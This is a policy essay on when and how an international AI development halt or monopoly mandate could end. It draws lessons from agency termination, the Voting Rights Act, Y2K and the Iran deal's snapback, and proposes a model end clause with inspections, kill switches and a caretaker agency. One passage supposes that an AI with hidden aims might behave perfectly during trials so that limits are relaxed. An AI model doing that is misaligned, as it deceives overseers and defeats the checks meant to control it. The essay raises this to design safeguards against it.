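Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 American federal organisations that existed in 1923, or 85%, still existed in 1973. His method missed any organisation created and abolished between those years. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) tracked federal agencies from their creation instead, and found that 62% of those created since 1946 had ended by 1997. Political turnover was one of the main causes.

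International bodies also end fairly often. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist. But some survive without making much progress toward their goals. Julia Gray examined international economic organisations in 2018 and classed about 38% as "zombies" of this kind, 52% as alive and 10% as dead.

Temporary missions and emergencies vary just as much:

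- The UN had set up 71 peacekeeping operations by 2025, and 11 were still running. Five of those dated from before 1980.
- American presidents had declared 58 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act before February 2019, and 31 were still in force.
- WHO declared eight international health emergencies between 2009 and 2024. All except the polio emergency ended within three and a half years.

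A mandate can close even if its end depends on someone's judgement. WHO's director-general decides when each health emergency ends, but he can see case numbers and gains little by waiting. The old peacekeeping missions in places such as Kashmir and Cyprus remain open because there has been no political settlement. In such cases, vague goals may be partly a symptom of disputes that would last a long time anyway, because negotiators choose vague words for disputes they cannot resolve.

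Lewis's finding about turnover is less encouraging for an AI mandate. A new government can abolish an agency its predecessor created, but a change of government in one country would not be enough to end a halt if the United States and China both have to agree to end it.

### "Justified confidence" and "due caution"

Some AI proposals have goals as open-ended as Bosnia's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, favours a halt until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. A survey could measure the field's confidence, but not whether it was justified. "The field" also has no list of members, so somebody would have to choose whose confidence counts. The paper is a research agenda, and one of its questions is what a successful end state would be, so the phrase is fine as a placeholder, but negotiators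 should not copy it into an end clause.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows its goal to expand. In one place, they want the halt to last as long as it takes to solve critical alignment problems. In another, they want it to last until AI development can proceed without a set of risks that includes misuse and geopolitical instability. A scientific advance could meet the first condition, but the second, taken literally, could keep the halt in place as long as criminals and rival states exist.

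They also point out that a halt would help with mass unemployment, and that people who don't fear misalignment may support it for reasons like that. This would make a halt easier to start but harder to end. A government that joined to protect jobs would have no reason to leave just because researchers had solved alignment.

One suggested condition for ending the mandate is a monitored global project that proceeds with due caution. Inspectors could check particular precautions, but they couldn't prove from an accident-free record that the caution was sufficient, and a serious accident would suggest that it hadn't been. An official who approved the project would also be blamed for the next accident. Courts routinely apply similar phrases, such as "reasonable care", because they have thousands of earlier cases to compare and must reach a verdict. An AI certifier would have no such cases, and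 would need to reach a verdict only if the mandate required one.

A long AI halt would employ inspectors and safety researchers whose jobs depended on it, possibly including the experts whose confidence was required to end it. But AI companies would lobby to end the halt because they would have a great deal of money to gain. Bosnia's High Representative never faced opponents with that much to spend, so an AI halt may be less likely than his office was to drag on for decades.

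Negotiators could keep a phrase such as "justified confidence" as the stated aim and attach a closed list of findings to it. Adding a finding would require the same majority as adopting the original list, and a named body would have to answer yes or no on each one by a fixed date. Under these rules, the Steering Board would have had to mark Bosnia's rule-of-law objective as complete at the end of 2008 or vote openly to add more laws to it.

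## Does a quiet period show that the danger has passed or that the mandate works?

Even a mandate with a closed list of findings needs a rule for what to do if nothing happens. Suppose an emergency mandate has run for five years without a serious incident. Critics say the danger has passed, or was never as great as people feared. The project's leaders say their work has kept things calm, and that the calm would end if the mandate did. The lack of incidents fits both explanations equally well.

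### Two prevention paradoxes

People often call this the prevention paradox, but Geoffrey Rose, the epidemiologist who described the paradox in 1981, meant that a preventive measure can bring a large benefit to a population while offering little to each person who takes part. If a measure halves a yearly risk of death from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, it saves 6,000 lives a year in a country of 60 million, but each person has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among them. Rose's examples included seat belts and immunisation. An AI mandate might likewise have trouble keeping public support, because each citizen would notice the products it delayed more than a small cut in the risk of catastrophe.

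In April 2020 the German virologist Christian Drosten used the phrase "prevention paradox" in a second sense, to mean that successful prevention removes the visible evidence that it was needed. Early testing had helped to keep Germany's intensive-care wards half empty, and people were claiming that the country had overreacted, he said in an interview quoted by CodeBlue, a Malaysian health news site. The more severe a disease is, the rarer a government has to keep it to protect the hospitals. If the government succeeds, most people never know anyone who is ill, as *Mechanics of pandemics* explains. The philosopher Boudry pointed out in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it* that success also limits what people learn about the disease. For ending a mandate, this second sense of the paradox is the one that matters.

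### An argument that cannot lose

The paradox is real, but it can also be used to make a bad argument for never ending a mandate. According to this argument, an incident shows that the mandate is needed and calm shows that it works, so the mandate should continue in either case.

A year with an incident and a year without one cannot both be evidence that the danger persists. Before the year begins, a person's confidence that the danger persists must equal the average of the confidence she would have after each outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. If an incident would raise her confidence, a year without one must lower it, at least slightly.

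Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger persists, and that if it does, it has a 1% chance of causing an incident in any year. She then puts the chance of an incident in the coming year at 0.5%. An incident would raise her estimate that the danger persists to 100%, while a quiet year would lower it to 0.495/0.995, or about 49.7%. The fall is tiny because a quiet year was very likely whether or not the danger persisted.

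The mandate's defenders can better argue that a quiet period looks the same whether the mandate is working or the danger has passed. Suppose the official gives equal odds to three possibilities: the danger has passed, the danger persists but the mandate contains it, or the danger persists and the mandate is failing. Only a failing mandate would produce incidents, with a 20% chance each year. After ten quiet years, the chance that the mandate is failing drops from 33% to about 5%, and the other two possibilities rise to about 47% each. Her confidence that the danger persists falls from 67% to 53%, but only because a failing mandate has become less likely. She still can't tell whether the danger has passed or the mandate is containing it, which she needs to know to judge whether it is safe to stop.

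An incident doesn't clearly favour the mandate either. It shows that the danger is real and that the mandate failed to prevent it, which might be a reason to replace the mandate.

### How slowly calm adds up

If the yearly chance of an incident is p, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a yearly chance of about 45%, five quiet years in a row would still happen 5% of the time, so at that threshold five quiet years rule out only higher yearly chances. For longer periods, the highest yearly chance that can't be ruled out is about 3/n, so ruling out a 1% yearly chance takes about 300 quiet years.

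| Quiet years | Highest yearly chance of an incident not ruled out at 95% confidence | Belief in a danger that shows itself in 1% of years, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 45% | 48.7% |
| 20 | 14% | 45.0% |
| 100 | 3% | 26.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 4.7% |

Even these figures make a quiet period look like stronger evidence than it is. They assume that the yearly chance of an incident stays the same, but AI changes so fast that a quiet year with one generation of models may be weak evidence about the next. They also describe the chance of an incident while the mandate is in force, but the decision to end it depends on what would happen without it.

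A quiet period is stronger evidence that a danger has passed if the danger would otherwise cause frequent incidents. If a persisting danger would cause a visible incident in half of all years, five quiet years would lower a 50% probability that it persists to about 3%. Certifiers should therefore look for small, frequent signs of trouble instead of waiting for a rare disaster.

### Ginsburg's umbrella

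U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about the same problem in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties with a history of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing any voting rule. Congress intended this requirement, called preclearance, to last five years, but renewed it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. The 2006 renewal passed the House 390 to 33 and the Senate 98 to 0, and extended preclearance until 2031. The formula that determined which places needed approval still relied on data from the 1960s and early 1970s.

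By 2006 the record looked much calmer. In Mississippi, 6.7% of black adults were registered to vote in 1965, compared with 69.9% of white adults. By 2004 the figures were 76.1% and 72.3%. Federal lawyers had objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance, but to only 0.16% in the decade before the 2006 renewal.

The law's defenders argued that preclearance was deterring discrimination that would otherwise return. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that this reasoning would make the law "effectively immune from scrutiny", because people could always credit deterrence for a clean record. The Court struck down the formula by five votes to four, which ended preclearance wherever the formula had required it. The majority accepted that discrimination still existed, but objected that Congress was singling out states on the basis of 40-year-old facts.

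Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, compared the decision to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". She also described a catch-22 for any law that needs renewal. If the law works, there is less discrimination to justify renewing it, and if it doesn't, there is little reason to keep it. Roberts and Ginsburg each identified a real problem with the other's argument. The law can never end if deterrence can explain any clean record, but if a clean record is always grounds for repeal, any law that works can be repealed for working.

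Some officials had clearly been waiting for federal review of their voting laws to end. Within 24 hours of Shelby County v. Holder, the 2013 Supreme Court ruling that effectively ended this review, Texas announced that a voter identification law the review had blocked would take effect. North Carolina soon passed a broad set of voting restrictions, which a federal appeals court struck down in 2016 for targeting black voters.

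The effect on voting is less clear. Komisarchik and White (2025), in *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, used voter files to compare counties that had needed preclearance with counties that had not, before and after 2013. They found that gaps in registration and turnout between black and white voters did not significantly worsen during the study period. They think this is mainly because states and counties changed relatively little, not because voters mobilised in response. Votebeat's *Shelby County decision widened racial gap in voter turnout, new study finds* (2024) reports a study that found the turnout gap had widened. Researchers still disagree even though they can compare many counties over several elections, and an AI certifier would have far less evidence to work with.

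Blocked attempts can show that a danger persists even while a safeguard is working, and Ginsburg had evidence of this kind. Preclearance had blocked over 700 changes between 1982 and 2006, and officials had altered or withdrawn more than 800 others. But the danger seems to have been shrinking. Federal lawyers raised 626 objections from 1982 to 2004 but only 76 from 2000 to 2012, so at least 550 of the 626 came before 2000. The drop may partly reflect a ruling in 2000 that narrowed the grounds for objecting. Even so, the blocked changes were a better guide than the clean record, since they suggested that the danger had shrunk but not gone away.

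### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Repairs cost an estimated several hundred billion dollars worldwide, including about $100 billion in the United States. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none would have happened anyway.

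Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less than the United States or started much later, yet they also had few serious failures. If the repairs had prevented disaster, places that made fewer of them should have had more trouble. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary, partly because schools and small businesses that had done little also came through well.

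The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the low spenders relied less on old computer systems. They also used software that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere, and late starters could copy methods others had paid to develop. Italy's experience is good evidence that checking every machine in every school was unnecessary, but weaker evidence that American banks could have skipped their repairs.

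Engineers also had direct evidence that the fault was real, because they had set the clocks on test machines forward and watched programs fail. A few failures still occurred. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

Comparing countries under an AI mandate could mislead in the same way. If one country left the mandate and nothing bad happened there, this might be because the other countries were still counting chips and guarding models.

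### Evidence that can separate the two explanations

Some observations should come out differently depending on whether the danger has passed or the mandate is holding it back.

| Evidence | If the mandate is containing a danger | If the danger has passed | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Inspectors keep stopping serious attempts | Attempts stop, although inspectors search as hard as before | Deterrence also reduces attempts |
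| Surprise tests | Inspectors find planted violations and some real ones | Inspectors find only the planted ones | Real violations may be harder to find |
| Trial relaxations | Trouble increases where the limits are looser | Nothing changes | People may behave well until the trial is over |
| Comparison between places | Places with weaker controls have more trouble | Places differ little | Weakly controlled places benefit from controls elsewhere |

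Near misses and surprise tests are much more useful together. Suppose inspectors find 80% of the secret chip clusters that testers plant, and real clusters are equally easy to find. If three real ones existed, the inspectors would have only a 0.8% chance of missing them all. Finding none would then be good evidence that there are few or none. Without the planted clusters, nobody could tell whether there were no real clusters or the inspectors were failing to find them. Tests of defences, such as disguised DNA orders, serve the same purpose.

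An agency that counts its own near misses can exaggerate by describing every rejected application as a catastrophe averted. Outsiders should classify the cases, using definitions written before the count begins. Even an honest count cannot show how many people would try something dangerous if the mandate ended, because only relaxing the mandate can show that.

The Voting Rights Act allowed small relaxations of this kind. A state or county could "bail out" of preclearance if it had met several conditions for ten years, including having no voting changes refused and losing no discrimination suits. A court could bring it back under preclearance if it later committed a violation. This let the government learn from releasing one county at a time, whereas the 2013 ruling released all of them at once.

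Drosten also complained that Germans looked only at their own country and not at New York or Spain, where the epidemic was much worse. If a global AI mandate worked everywhere, there would be no harder-hit place to compare with. Member countries could preserve some basis for comparison by introducing or relaxing minor rules at different times, preferably in random order so that the safest countries did not all go first.

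### When one failure is too many

Trial relaxations work well for voting rules because courts can strike down a bad law, though they cannot always undo the elections held under it. They are much more dangerous where one failure could be irreversible. To show with 95% confidence that a relaxation carries less than a 1% risk of catastrophe, people would have to try it about 300 times without a catastrophe. If the risk were 1%, those trials would have a 95% chance of causing at least one.

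The members could limit trials to changes whose failures would be small and repairable. They might, for example, raise the ceiling on training compute at one closely monitored site, count the unauthorised actions by the resulting model, and shut the site down if the count rose. A handover in stages could include many such trials.

This approach depends on small failures appearing before large ones, as they often do in engineering. But an AI with hidden aims, or a government that planned to break the limits, might behave perfectly throughout a trial to get the limits permanently relaxed. Successful trials can therefore justify another small step, but they are poor evidence that it would be safe to let anyone build superintelligence.

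A trial would also need its own containment, including limits on what participants could publish or take elsewhere, because ending the trial would not undo a publication.

### Should the absence of incidents be a condition?

Finke considers relaxing the limits on AI if there have been no AI-related incidents, though even he gives a clean record under the limits little weight. The idea has some appeal because his agreement would restrict training new models, while people could probably keep using systems at least as powerful as today's. Incidents would therefore still occur and reveal something about the world's ability to manage AI.

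Expecting no AI incidents at all is also unrealistic. One database Finke cites lists 370 in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. An end clause would have to set a severity threshold and a length of time, such as five years without a serious incident.

Waiting for five consecutive years without a serious incident could take much longer than five years. If each year has an independent 10% chance of a serious incident, the average wait is about seven years. At 30% it is about 17 years, and at 50% it is 62. Ordinary crime with existing models could therefore keep the mandate in force for decades, even if the danger from new models had passed.

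The long wait also makes the staged incidents that Finke worries about more effective, since one every few years would keep the mandate in force. A company that benefits from the restrictions, a government that fears its rivals, and an official whose job depends on the mandate would all have a motive to stage one. Developers who wanted the mandate to end would instead be tempted to hide incidents, most of all near the end of a clean period. An incident can also go unnoticed when nobody is trying to hide it, as when Anthropic took seven months to find an intrusion in its own records.

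Under a better clause, a serious incident could delay relaxing the mandate, but a clean record alone could not justify relaxing it. Investigators independent of the project would ask whether the mandate's restrictions could have prevented the incident. An attack that used a freely available model might justify improving cyber security, but it would be little evidence about whether one project should keep its monopoly on frontier training.

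If investigators could not tell who had caused an incident, the clause could extend the waiting period by six months instead of restarting it, so that a saboteur would gain months rather than years. These extensions would need a total limit, or a saboteur could keep prolonging the waiting period indefinitely. A quiet year should count toward the waiting period only if surprise tests that year showed that inspectors would probably have noticed a serious incident.

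## How could an end clause weigh stopping too early against stopping too late?

Even after studying a quiet period carefully, the members of a mandate will usually be unsure whether the danger has passed. They then have to choose which mistake to risk. A simple rule, offered here only as an illustration, shows what the choice depends on. The members should keep the mandate for another year only if:

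(catastrophe risk without it − catastrophe risk with it) × loss from a catastrophe > entrenchment risk × loss from entrenchment + ordinary costs

All the risks are yearly. Entrenchment means that the mandate's holder becomes impossible to remove, and ordinary costs include delayed medicines and lost income.

Suppose catastrophe and entrenchment would be equally large losses, the mandate carries a 0.5% risk of entrenchment, and there are no ordinary costs. If the catastrophe risk is 1.0% without the mandate and 0.4% with it, the mandate removes 0.6 percentage points of risk. That is more than the entrenchment risk, so the members should keep it. If the catastrophe risk without the mandate falls to 0.8% and the risk with it stays at 0.4%, the mandate removes only 0.4 points, and they should end it.

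The rule can therefore favour ending a mandate while the world is still dangerous. It would end one at a yearly risk of 0.8%, which adds up to about 33% over fifty years. The threshold also depends on how bad entrenchment would be. Someone who thought entrenchment half as bad as a catastrophe would keep the mandate until the yearly risk without it fell below 0.65%, instead of 0.9%.

### Who supplies the numbers

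The mandate's holder knows most about the danger and would probably supply most of the estimates. In the second case above, it could reverse the answer by reporting a catastrophe risk of 1.0% instead of 0.8%, or an entrenchment risk of 0.3% instead of 0.5%. A few years without either outcome would not prove its estimates wrong.

A different group should therefore make each estimate. Outside researchers could estimate the danger after a handover, and the governments and courts that would have to remove the holder could estimate how hard removal would be. If reasonable estimates give different answers, the formula cannot settle whether to end the mandate, and the members should ask which mistake, stopping too early or too late, they could still correct.

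The rule also omits the value of waiting to learn. Suppose the risk without the mandate is equally likely to be 0.4% or 1.2%, another year of research would show which, and the members could never restore a mandate they had ended. The average risk is 0.8%, so under the rule the members would end the mandate now. Keeping it for the year would add 0.1 points of total risk. But the members could then end it if the risk was low and keep it if the risk was high, which would lower total risk by about 1.5 points on average over the next ten years. A project could make this argument every year, so it should have to name the study it is waiting for and the result that would change the decision.

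A yearly comparison also leaves out two things. Each year in power may make the holder harder to remove later. And if the danger comes mainly from the moment someone launches superintelligence, waiting only postpones it unless people use the time to learn how to make the launch safer. If a year of preparation cuts the chance of disaster at launch from 10% to 9.4%, for example, that year removes 0.6 percentage points of risk.

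### All conditions, or any one?

An end clause could require all three of verified alignment, defensive stability and a working verification regime, or accept any one of them. Suppose a certifier has an 80% chance of finding each condition met if the danger has passed, and a 5% chance of wrongly finding it met if the danger remains. If the three findings were independent, the results would be as follows.

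| Conditions required | Chance of ending a mandate that should end | Chance of ending a mandate that should continue |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 90% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 99% | 14% |

The 0.01% figure is far too optimistic, because the findings would not be independent. If all three relied on the project's records, one set of false records could make all three wrong. The conditions also protect against different things, so accepting any one would leave large gaps, and accepting any two could leave out verification.

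Requiring all three findings makes sense for a decision that nobody can reverse. But it lets people who want the mandate to continue keep it going by obstructing just one of them. If one finding is enough, a single faked finding could end the mandate. Setting a date, as Finke does in recommending a five-year limit, can prevent endless obstruction. The drafters then have to decide whether the mandate ends as soon as either the date arrives or the required findings are made, or only after both.

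### How the Iran deal joined dates to findings

In the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers and the EU, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal used both dates and findings. Its implementation plan, *Annex V*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), divides the process into "Days".

| Stage | Trigger | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Day | The IAEA verifies that Iran has taken a list of steps | Arrived in January 2016 |
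| Transition Day | Eight years after the deal took effect, or the IAEA's broader conclusion that all Iran's nuclear material is in peaceful use, whichever is earlier | Arrived by date in October 2023 |
| Termination Day | Ten years after the deal took effect, unless the earlier UN sanctions have returned | In dispute since October 2025 |

Transition Day would come on the *earlier* of the two dates, so good conduct could bring it forward but breaches could not delay it. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and Iran began breaching its obligations in July 2019, but UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme still expired in October 2023, according to The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*.

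In the UK government's *E3 statement ahead of Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Transition Day* (2023), Britain, France and Germany said they would keep their sanctions on Iran because it had more than 18 times the enriched uranium the deal allowed. The EU also kept its own, according to Skoog in *Briefing by EU Ambassador Skoog*. The UN restrictions lapsed automatically, but the European ones stayed in force because someone had to act to lift them. An end date therefore works reliably only for powers that expire without further action.

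If Transition Day had been set at the *later* of the two, the missile restrictions would have lasted until the IAEA reached its conclusion, possibly forever. The negotiators accepted a fixed date and added a way to bring the sanctions back.

### How snapback worked

Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), any state in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". Unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue sanctions relief, the old sanctions returned automatically. This meant that Russia and China, which could veto new sanctions, could not veto the return of the old ones. The state that complained could call off this "snapback" within the 30 days if the problem was solved, and the sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that had followed the rules.

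The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but the Council's president ruled that the country was no longer a participant, according to Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*. The mechanism was due to expire on Termination Day, 18 October 2025. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told Just Security that Britain, France and Germany were in a tough position because they would lose the mechanism if they didn't use it before then.

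The three countries offered Iran more time if it let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), they said Iran had not engaged with the offer. On 28 August they notified the Council, citing a uranium stockpile more than 40 times the agreed limit.

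The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran failed on 19 September, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions. A Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have returned on 27 September.

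China, Iran and Russia say the sanctions never returned. Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, argue that the three European countries had no standing to complain, because they had stopped meeting their own commitments and had not completed the deal's dispute procedure. On this view, the resolution expired on 18 October.

Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, points out that the Europeans had themselves earlier used the argument about the dispute procedure, against Iran. The wording still favours Britain, since the resolution requires the Council to consider "any opinion" from the deal's advisory board, which suggests there might not be one. But no court or other neutral body had the job of deciding who was right. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating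 Oversight Vacuum* shows that the Council's permanent members were still divided in June 2026 over whether the sanctions exist.

### What snapback failed to restore

The Council was also supposed to have a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but appointing them required consensus, so the panel never had any members (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Sedehi adds that the committee overseeing the sanctions also works by consensus, even when setting its agenda. Snapback restored the sanctions, at least in the Secretariat's view, but could not make the monitoring work.

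It could not restore lost knowledge either. Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Iran International reports that Iran, Russia and China also argued that the IAEA's duty to report under the resolution ended in October 2025. Monitoring should continue after the limits it checks have ended, because people need it most when deciding whether to restore those limits.

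Snapback was meant to correct for ending sanctions too early, but it also cancelled the resolution's ten-year end date. The old sanctions it restored had no expiry date, so a permanent member can now keep them in place through the same reverse veto that prolonged the sanctions on Iraq.

### Handing over one power at a time

An AI mandate could give each power its own test and its own default, rather than moving several measures at once as the Iran deal did.

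| Power | Test before handover | If the members miss the date |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about test results | Outside reviewers agree that publication would not help attackers | Security-cleared auditors receive the results |
| Control of chips | A permanent inspectorate reliably finds chip clusters that testers have hidden | The inspectorate takes over the chip register |
| Monopoly on frontier training | All three findings, on alignment, defences and verification | Limits on training stay, but the project loses its special authority |
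| Enforcement | National regulators and courts have the laws and staff they need | Existing limits stay, and a court must approve each use of force |

A deadlock need not lead to catastrophe or entrenchment if the limits stay in place while the mandate passes to a new holder. For example, a caretaker agency could guard and run the project's existing models but have no right to train more capable ones.

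Under this arrangement, people might steal the models during the transfer, the caretaker would know less about them than the project did, and the caretaker might become entrenched too. But a caretaker that cannot build a stronger AI would find it harder to make itself impossible to remove.

The members also need some way to take control if the people running the project refuse to give it up. Forethought suggests putting data centres in several founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members can use. If engineers can make it work, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt it. This would give members other than the United States some practical control as well as a legal claim, though someone might copy a decrypted model while it was running, and half the computing power would still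 be in the United States.

### When limits should come back

A good reversal clause makes it safer to end a mandate. In the first example, ending the mandate left a 1.0% yearly risk of catastrophe, while keeping it left a total risk of 0.9%, with 0.4% from catastrophe and 0.5% from entrenchment. If restoring limits in time would prevent one catastrophe in five, the risk after ending would fall to 0.8%, and the members should end the mandate. But if the former holder also had more than a 0.1% chance each year of using the clause to regain power permanently, ending the mandate would again be riskier than keeping it.

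A reversal clause should therefore restore the limits without restoring the old holder's monopoly. It also needs protection against false alarms. If any one of ten members could trigger it, and each had a 5% chance per year of doing so without good reason, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 40%. Independent inspectors should have to confirm the problem, and the restored limits should have their own expiry date.

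Snapback protected only one side of the Iran deal. The United States reimposed its own sanctions in 2018 while Iran was complying, and Iran had no similar way to recover what it had given up. A country that surrenders chips under an AI mandate will want a remedy if the other members break their promises.

### A model clause

The clause below would end only the monopoly on frontier training. Afterwards, licensed developers could train models under common limits, and a separate ban on superintelligence would continue. The numbers are illustrative.

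1. **Indicator.** The monopoly ends when a panel answers yes to three questions. Did the last two generations of models misbehave no more often than their developers had predicted before training? Did inspectors find at least 90% of the chip clusters that testers hid in the past year, and explain every sign of a real one? Did defenders contain the strongest existing model in at least 300 surprise exercises, without a failure?
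2. **Evidence.** The project keeps every model and record. Inspectors choose their own samples, run any model and interview staff in private. If they cannot check something, the panel answers "unknown".
3. **Certifier.** Nine panel members and nine deputies take office before the mandate begins, with their budget already paid. A yes needs six votes.
4. **Deadline.** The panel answers every January. If all three answers are yes, the monopoly ends 60 days later unless members with 60% of the votes object and publish their reasons. No member has more than 30% of the votes.
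5. **Default.** If the monopoly has not ended after three years, or the panel finds that the project hid evidence, the limits continue. The project gives its models, records and authority to a caretaker agency that the members have already staffed.
6. **Reversal.** If an answer stops being true after the monopoly ends, inspectors may freeze the training of more capable models for 30 days. The panel may extend the freeze to 180 days, and members with 60% of the votes may renew it for six months at a time. A court settles disputes about validity within 14 days, and the freeze continues meanwhile.

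The rule that silence means approval has a precedent in the Iran deal. When the deal's joint commission recommended allowing certain nuclear-related activities, the recommendation took effect unless the Security Council rejected it within five working days.

### Trying to break the clause

A project that wanted to keep its monopoly could hide evidence so that the panel kept answering "unknown", but the default removes most of the reward for this. Suppose the project would gain one extra year if nobody noticed, but lose its remaining three years if somebody did. Hiding evidence would then gain it time on average only if the chance of discovery was below 25%. A project that wanted to end the mandate early, perhaps to sell its AI, might hide failures instead. Inspectors could catch some of these by running the models themselves. The clause is weakest against models that inspectors don't know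 about, where a reversal would help only if someone found the model in time.

A member that blocked every vote could not stop the panel from working, because the panel's members, deputies and money would already be in place. It also could not prevent a justified ending or the transfer to a caretaker. With at most 30% of the votes, it could not end a freeze alone, but two large members together could. A powerful member could also declare the process void, as Russia and China did with snapback. The court could rule against it but might not be able to enforce the ruling.

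The United States and China might refuse to sign without a veto. If the other members had to give them one, a veto over lifting the limits would be less dangerous than a veto over replacing the project. The first could make the limits last too long, while the second could leave the same people in power indefinitely.

The draft has no quick response to a *sudden jump in capability*. If the project trains a model far more capable than anyone predicted, the panel might not meet again until January, and inspectors can't freeze training until the monopoly ends. The clause needs another rule that whenever a model exceeds its predicted abilities by an agreed margin, its developer must stop training at once and the panel must report within 14 days.

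Such a jump would probably make both the technology and its holder more dangerous. Suppose the catastrophe risk without limits and the risk of entrenchment both rose to 3% a year, while the limits still held the catastrophe risk at 0.4%. Lifting the limits would then mean a total risk of 3% a year, keeping them under the same project would mean 3.4%, and keeping them under a caretaker with a 0.5% risk of entrenchment would mean 0.9%. But the caretaker could take over only if the members could still get control of the model, so the kill switches and the divided encryption would have to be working before the jump.
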